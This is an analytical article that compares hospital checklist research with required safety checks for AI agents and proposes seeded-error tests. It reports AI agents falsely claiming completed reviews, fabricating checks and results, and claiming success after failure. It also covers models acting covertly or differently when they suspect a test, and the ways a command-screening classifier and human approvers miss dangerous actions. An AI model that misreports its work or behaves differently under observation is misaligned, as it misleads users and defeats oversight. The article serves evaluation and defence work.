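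Developers can also train a model to reason from a written policy instead of putting the rule in a prompt. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on a policy against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

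However, the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this suspicion made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement may disappear when a model believes its work is real, much as surgical teams may follow a checklist better when they notice an observer. The lower rate of covert actions is good evidence that the training worked in these tests. It is weaker evidence that the written reasoning prevented those actions, because the training changed the models' behaviour and written reasoning together.

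### Reports of checks that never happened

False reports are easier to measure than unfaithful reasoning. The software that runs an agent can log every command, so researchers can compare the agent's claims with its actions. To make the same comparison in a hospital, they have to put a camera in the room.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service. The files were small enough for every model to process, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

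Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file completely unread in 68% of 1,140 reviews. They disclosed the gap in only 20% of those incomplete reviews. In 53% they falsely claimed the review was complete, and in the rest they did not mention the gap. Models differed in how they misled the user. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed completeness in 59% of its incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 did so in only 10% but left the gap unmentioned in 66%.

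These false claims hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more (77%), but a user who knew it was incomplete could go back and check the files.

The rates may be unusually high because the researchers chose demanding reviews and developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the rates could be higher in ordinary use if agents report more honestly when they suspect a test.

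*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between programmers and coding agents doing real work. The researchers checked 435 of the agents' reports against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved, while only 4% misstated which actions had taken place or what they had changed, and 6% misstated the result of a check.

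In real work, agents more often overstate what a check showed than invent a check. In one case, an agent tested a rebuilt plug-in with a simulated program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it. In another case, an agent filtered a code checker's output to show only the summary, then said everything was clean. A later check found an error and showed that the summary line could appear despite errors.

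The 4% probably understates how often agents invent checks, because users object when something visibly fails. If an agent claims to have run a test that it never ran and the code happens to work, users don't have much reason to complain.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured a related problem, agents claiming to have completed tasks when they have not. The agents handled simulated customer requests, and the final state of a database showed whether they had succeeded. When agents failed airline and retail tasks, they claimed success nearly half the time. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the service, they did so in 3% of failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result, though telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

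The table compares these rates, which cover different kinds of false claim.

| Source | False claim | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Agent claimed a complete review but left a file unread | 1,140 file reviews | 36% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Same | 774 incomplete file reviews | 53% |
| Yang and colleagues | Agent made at least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports on real coding work | 37% |
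| Yang and colleagues | Agent misstated its actions | 339 claims that users challenged | 4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Agent misstated the result of a check | 339 claims that users challenged | 6% |
| Advani | Agent claimed success after failing | 1,288 failed airline and retail tasks | 47% |
| Advani | Same | 442 failed telecom tasks | 3% |

Research agents also invent checks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one that reported a "robustness check" in which it claimed to have catalogued 30 passages in one historical text and 14 items in another. The code it ran contained no such catalogue, but an AI grader gave the report full marks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its developers inspected. It also warns that many studies do not distinguish invented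 numbers from real ones attributed to the wrong experiment.

An invented check is most dangerous when the agent acts on it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights through a website. The agent twice skipped a requested snapshot of the page, yet described the page as if it had seen it. It then added both flights to a real calendar with the status "confirmed", although the booking was incomplete.

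AI companies have begun to look for false claims of completion. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores them in its system cards, the safety reports published with each release, for the Claude 5 models. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6. An audit guide, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, recommends comparing ticked checklists with the log.

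Training may be part of the cause. If a grader sees only the final report, a confident claim of completeness can earn the same reward as a complete review, with much less work. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. The training clearly did not solve the problem, but we can't tell whether it helped, because nobody ran o3 through the same reviews before and after it.

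Asking another AI model to judge the agent's work may not help much, particularly if confident language sways the judge. In Advani's airline, retail and telecom tasks, no AI judge scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from true ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Yang and colleagues did much better by telling a model what kinds of false claim to look for and making it compare each claim with the log. This method caught 87% of false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. About 9% of the claims flagged by this method were sound.

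### When reasoning before an action does real work

Written reasoning is most likely to matter when the model has to combine several facts to find the right action. The model may well need to write out the steps if, for example, the answer depends on which programs have used the directory since the job began. If the directory is plainly full of temporary files, the model probably has the right answer before it writes anything, so the risk check is unlikely to change what the agent does, though it may still be a useful record.

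A check can also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when an agent keeps an old note that a file is unlocked and the file is then locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with the note and in 10 without it. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 to 21. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements so that the model could tell new from old halved these errors. A risk check from the start of a long job may therefore be worse than none if another program has since saved files in the directory. Surgical teams confirm which side they are operating on again just before the incision for much the same reason.

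An agent with accurate facts can still break a rule if it doesn't draw a conclusion from them. In the lock task, the models broke the rule in 32% and 16% of attempts even when they had a correct table. When the researchers edited only the statements about locks in finished reasoning, the action changed in just one pair. The agent seems to follow the plan its reasoning arrives at, so a reviewer who corrects a fact in the risk check should have the agent reason again from the corrected fact.

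A developer can test the risk check an agent writes before deleting a directory by making two copies of the directory and putting a file that a running program needs in only one. The agent should list the contents of both copies, mention the file where it exists, and delete only the copy without it. The developer can then check the log to see whether the agent looked, and compare the two decisions to see whether what it found affected them. If the agent writes the same reassuring text about both copies and deletes both, the check is hollow.

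## What the hospital findings predict for required checks in AI agents

Hospitals have had more than 15 years to learn how required checks go wrong. Developers who require an AI agent to write a risk assessment before it acts may face the same problems, if the causes apply to language models as well as people. The table lists five predictions, each with the hospital finding it is based on and a result that would refute it.

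| Prediction | Hospital finding | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting completed reasoning fields overstates checking | Copenhagen records showed 89% of items as done, and researchers heard 47% | Logs show a matching check for nearly every completed field, in routine work as well as in tests |
| A check required before every action turns into stock text on routine ones | Staff ticked missing pacemaker leads as present every morning | Agents catch as many planted errors when they must check every action as when they must check only risky ones |
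| More required checks weaken each one | Staff complain of checklist fatigue, but the best direct test found none | An agent catches the same share of one kind of planted error with 40 required checks as with four |
| A model that reviews its own plan makes a primed check | Double checks in Sydney, nearly all primed, came with no clear fall in errors | A reviewer that has read the agent's reasons catches as many planted errors as one that has not |
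| Grading the text improves the text more than the action | Ontario hospitals reported over 98% compliance, with no matching fall in complications | Agents whose written checks earn better grades also take clearly fewer harmful actions |

### Completed fields without checks behind them

An agent writes its own risk assessment, and few users read the log of its commands, so most users are in much the same position as a hospital manager who sees only the ticks on a checklist. There is already strong evidence that agents report checks they haven't completed. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, for example, agents falsely claimed a complete review 36% of the time.

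*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) helps locate the false claims by separating claims about actions, such as "I ran the tests", from claims about outcomes, such as "the service now works". Software can link an action claim to the command that performed the action. An outcome claim needs a command that verified the outcome, and the log often contained none in the cases the researchers coded by hand. When agents departed from their plans, their reports also shifted back towards describing the plan, much like a checklist filled in before the day's operations begin.

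Developers can calculate a false-tick rate for agents too. If an agent writes "backup exists" before 200 deletions and the log records a search for the backup before only 120 of them, the rate is 40%. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives AI judges a stricter procedure. The judge has to find the command, confirm that it returned relevant data, and check that the data support the claim, so an agent that consulted only one source can't be credited with cross-referencing.

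This method can be unfair in the same way the Copenhagen scoring was. An agent that listed the backups ten minutes ago may not need to list them again, so a missing command doesn't always mean the agent skipped the check. The scorer should accept earlier evidence as long as nothing could have changed since.

Agents also need an honest way to leave a field empty. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress notes for a long task should list pending checks separately from established results. An agent that resumes the task would then be less likely to mistake a pending check for an established result.

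An agent can complete its task without following the procedure. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) turned regulations into rules that software can test against an agent's full log. The researchers put agents under several kinds of pressure, including urgency and appeals to authority, and found that agents that still completed their tasks often broke many more of the rules. A manager who counted finished jobs or completed fields would miss these violations.

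### Routine actions and stock phrases

Hospital staff build up expectations by checking the same trolley every morning, and training could have a similar effect on a model. If reassuring text nearly always comes before a successful action in training, the model may learn to write that text regardless of the check's result.

*First Try Matters* (2025) offers indirect support from mathematics. It examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most tests fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Models also reflected more on easier problems, which needed it less. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that certain words recurred in reflections that only affirmed the previous step.

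Checking can confirm most answers without being hollow. Suppose 900 of 1,000 first answers are right. A perfect checker would confirm those 900, or 90% of the total. If reflection corrects 20 of the 100 wrong answers, it fixes 20% of the errors, even though only 2% of reflections produce a correction. To tell whether checks on routine deletions are hollow, a developer needs to know what share of the bad deletions they stop.

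Studies of agents that use tools suggest that it matters where reasoning takes place. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner sent small tasks to helpers that could search the web, run code or read files. With the small model Qwen3-8B in every role, the system answered 12.7% of 165 questions correctly when neither the planner nor the helpers reasoned first. It answered 23.0% correctly when only the planner reasoned and 15.8% when only the helpers did. Reasoning by the helpers added 6.1 seconds per question, while reasoning by the planner added 0.6 seconds. The planner also needed fewer tool calls when it reasoned.

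This fits the prediction, since reasoning helped most where there was a real choice to make. But the helpers were not writing safety checks, and researchers have not yet tested other model families in this system.

Reasoning sometimes made the planner worse by leading it to answer a question without using the tool it needed, word a web search to confirm an existing assumption, or conclude that a page was inaccessible without trying to open it. An agent that has to write a risk assessment could similarly argue at length that a backup must exist instead of looking for one.

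Stock text may also result from current training, which developers can change. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models specifically to verify solutions. The models became much more accurate at checking solutions, including those written by other models, and the paper suggests that they wrote fewer "fake" verifications.

Another remedy is to require reasoning only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that screens the riskier commands of the company's coding agent before they run. In the first stage it answers only yes or no, and in the second it reasons about the commands it flagged. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless commands, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. However, the share of dangerous commands that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a test with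 only 52 of them.

If the harmless and dangerous commands are comparable, the signal detection formulas give a rise in sensitivity (d′) from about 2.9 to 3.6 and a shift in the criterion from roughly zero to 0.85. The reasoning stage was better at telling the two kinds of command apart, but it needed more evidence to block one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

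### Adding rules to the prompt

Timm-Holzer and colleagues found that an extra briefing did not harm the time-out, so the hospital evidence for this prediction is weak. The AI evidence is stronger, but much of it has to be interpreted as carefully as whole-list compliance figures. A model that follows each of 40 instructions 95% of the time, independently of the rest, will follow all of them in 13% of its answers.

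*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured both figures. The share of answers that followed every instruction fell steadily as the researchers added more instructions. The share of individual instructions followed fell less, and only this smaller decline supports the prediction.

The decline may begin only after a certain number of rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models followed the rules well up to a threshold and then got worse quickly. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models also follow instructions less well when the input is longer, when they have a second task, and as a conversation goes on.

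Leaving out a keyword is like not saying an item aloud at a time-out. The prediction is that the checks an agent does complete become less likely to catch an error, and these tests do not establish whether that happens.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that developers should move compulsory checks from the prompt into ordinary software. Its example is a set of more than 20 rules, some of which the agent has forgotten by the fifth step. A program can check for a backup and block any deletion without one. This is a better forcing function than Vanderbilt's electronic time-out, which could detect only that a nurse had ticked the box. But a program cannot easily tell which of two similarly named directories the user meant.

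Rules in a prompt can still prevent many violations. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke an organisation's policies in 286 of 300 risky cases. Adding the rules to the prompt reduced this to 122, although the agents still lacked some of the facts they needed to apply the rules. A developer who removed useful rules for fear of overloading an agent could easily make it less safe.

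### A model that checks its own work

A model that reviews its own plan may have both problems that weaken a nurse's double check. It has just read its own arguments for the plan, and it has the same knowledge gaps as when it wrote them.

A new session does not contain the arguments from the original one. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewed its work better in a new session than when it reviewed the work twice in the original session. The two sets of reviews also differed in language, which may explain part of the result.

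A model that checks its own answers in a fresh session still has the gaps that led to its errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. If a model accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept 37% to 68% of its own at those ratios.

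Using a different model as the checker helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more correlated, so this problem could grow as models improve.

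The same model can still be a useful checker if it has new information. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a reviewer can compare several attempts at a task, notice where they disagree and look up the disputed fact, which the model may never have questioned while writing a single attempt. Models also seem to favour their own work less when there is a clear right answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts when software had confirmed that the corrections were right, and found little or no sign that they did. A model may therefore judge fairly whether a backup exists, even if it is a poor judge of whether its own plan is sensible.

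Anthropic's classifier is close to an independent check. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at spotting dangerous actions. The agent's explanations may have biased it, or the longer transcript may have been harder to process. Without the tool results, however, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

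Reviewers need some context, however. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a checker for customer-service agents that reads the whole conversation before the agent changes a booking or an order. If it blocks the change, it tells the agent which step is missing. The checker caught most policy violations while blocking about half as many actions as checkers that were given only the details of the proposed change. It is unclear whether it would do even better without the agent's side of the conversation.

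### Better reasoning and the same action

If a grader scores only the written check, a developer can raise the score without changing what the agent does. Researchers have not directly tested whether this happens with required risk assessments, but two experiments show how what an agent writes can differ from what it does.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, had small models audit their own reasoning before answering. Each model drafted several lines of reasoning, looked for steps that the evidence did not support, and repaired those steps. For one 8-billion-parameter model, on questions that combine facts from several documents, the repairs raised the share of reasoning with no detected fault from 33.7% to 81.4%. The share of answers that were exactly right barely changed, from 44.0% to 43.7%.

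The full system still beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which got 38.3% right. Since removing the repairs did not lower accuracy, that gain probably came from drafting several answers and choosing among them. The improvement in the written reasoning may also be smaller than it looks, because the same auditing method guided the repairs and scored the results. Sound reasoning is still useful to someone who reads it later, even if the answer is the same.

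Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. The agents should have left the program alone, but they made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. More reasoning made little difference. Over four levels of reasoning effort, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini correctly left alone went from 61.5% to 65.8%, with a margin of error of about seven points on each figure. More reasoning may help slightly, but the test was too small to establish that.

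Changing the instructions did more. The table gives the share of tasks that each model correctly left alone.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The second and third sets of instructions require the same check. An AI judge read Sonnet's logs and found that Sonnet realised the bug was already fixed about equally often under both sets, in 79.5% and 81.0% of tasks. But Sonnet left the program alone much more often when the instructions presented that as an acceptable result. The check did not help much if the agent still believed its job was to change something. Surgical teams may have the same difficulty when everyone expects the operation to start.

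The better instructions also made the agents more likely to wrongly leave a bug alone when an earlier repair had only partly fixed it. Sonnet did this with 81.3% of such bugs, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini with 93.6%, up from 77.3%. Neither model became worse at fixing bugs that nobody had touched. The instructions seem to have made the agents more likely to stop without making them much better at judging a doubtful repair.

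A fair test of the prediction would score reasoning and action separately. *LiveMACE* (2026) does this for agents that trade in financial markets. Software checks whether their trades obey a set of rules, and an AI auditor checks whether their reasoning identifies and interprets those rules correctly. A developer could reward the reasoning score in training and see whether the trading score changes.

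AI companies have their own reason to avoid grading a model's reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, people who monitor the model may learn less from it. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear drop in how useful the reasoning was to monitors, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough grading would make reasoning less useful to monitors, and it kept its policy of trying not to grade reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

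These accidents are modest evidence against a strong form of the prediction, because some grading evidently doesn't have to ruin the text. Apollo Research and OpenAI also greatly reduced covert actions by training on a written policy, so what a model writes and what it does can improve together.

### People who approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before running a command. That person can tire, and the evidence that these checks become hollow is better than it is for checks by surgical teams.

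Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company figure was 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so even careful users could reasonably approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do not agree to everything. But people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, and a plan is more likely than a single command to need changes.

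In a coding study, Anthropic used a seeded error to test whether people would catch a dangerous permission request. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with the text of an obviously dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

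The surgical teams in Mainz challenged 54% of the errors that Muensterer and colleagues planted, but the comparison with Anthropic's testers is loose because the testers were working in somebody else's test environment and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also justifying a decision to replace manual approval with its classifier. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like alarm fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the swap. If it didn't, testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to see the dangerous one late.

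The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and people refused six of the 116 it allowed. Adding an inattentive human approver to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Careful approvers could catch many more, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier for critical systems.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had told the software to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script may include only the script's name, while the damage depends on the code inside it.

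*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers not to interpret repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. It suggests designing permission requests to show whether the user could undo the action. Approvers could then focus on the few actions they can't undo.

### Where the analogy fails

A model does not get tired at the end of a shift. The testers' performance fell as sessions went on, but the classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands throughout. However, the classifier is a separate model with one narrow task. An agent that has worked for hours has a long record to keep track of, and the studies of long conversations suggest that it may follow its instructions less well, which could look like fatigue even though the cause is different.

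Models don't fear lawsuits or inspections either. Training rewards may have a similar influence if graders prefer reports that look complete, but developers can change those rewards, which hospitals can't do with the courts. Deference may still carry over. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that agents accept the premise of a bug report, as a junior colleague might accept the surgeon's word.

Members of a surgical team also know different things. An anaesthetist may notice a wrong weight, and a nurse may remember what the patient said on the ward. Five copies of one model have the same training, so their five approvals are weaker evidence than they seem.

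Developers can replay an agent's work, which is the greatest practical difference from hospitals. A developer can restore the same files and run the agent again, while nobody can repeat an operation with one fact changed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) uses replay to test whether an agent's work was correct. Separately, an AI model labels the self-checks in the agent's log without assessing correctness.

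### A seeded-error test for agents

Suppose an agent has to delete 200 directories and write a risk assessment before each deletion. Its developer includes 20 directories that shouldn't be deleted, each with a recent file or a missing backup that a careful check would reveal. The developer intercepts every deletion before it takes effect. If the agent stops before deleting 11 of the 20, it has caught 55% of the errors.

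The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 32% to 77%. About 95 seeded errors would narrow the margin to ten percentage points either way, and about 380 would narrow it to five. The developer would need about 160 seeded errors for each version of the check to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 55% to 70% between two versions. An agent could work through these in a day or two, but the errors need to be different, because running the same 20 five times reveals little about any other error.

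In Mainz, nobody knew whether a silent colleague had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing. We can also use the log to tell these two failures apart in agents. The invented figures below divide the 20 seeds by whether the agent looked inside the directory.

| | Stopped | Tried to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Looked inside | 9 | 5 |
| Did not look | 2 | 4 |

In four cases the agent never looked at the directory's contents. Software could prevent this by listing them before it allows a deletion. In five cases the agent looked and carried on, so requiring another look would not help. The developer might do better to state in the instructions that leaving a directory alone counts as success. The two cases in which the agent stopped without looking may be due to luck or general caution.

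The other 180 deletions matter too, since an agent that refuses everything will catch every seed. If an agent catches 11 seeds but also stops at nine of the sound deletions (5%), 11 of its 20 stops are right. In real work, where perhaps one target in 1,000 is wrong, the same agent would be right in only about 1% of its stops. The people who handle those stops will soon be in the position of a nurse whose badly adjusted monitor keeps giving false alarms.

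OpenAI recommends that tests match the mix and length of real work, and reports that better results on tests built from past incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Anthropic's incident log contains some realistic examples of errors to seed. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and it chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent, asked to clean up a project's old branches, issued a command to delete them from the shared copy as well. Developers should place some seeded errors late in long tasks and make them much rarer than one in ten, in case the agent performs better when errors are common.

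They can test human approvers with the same seeds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests sending reviewers materially wrong proposals and blocking those proposals before they take effect. If reviewers approve them as a formality, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the company's policy allows.
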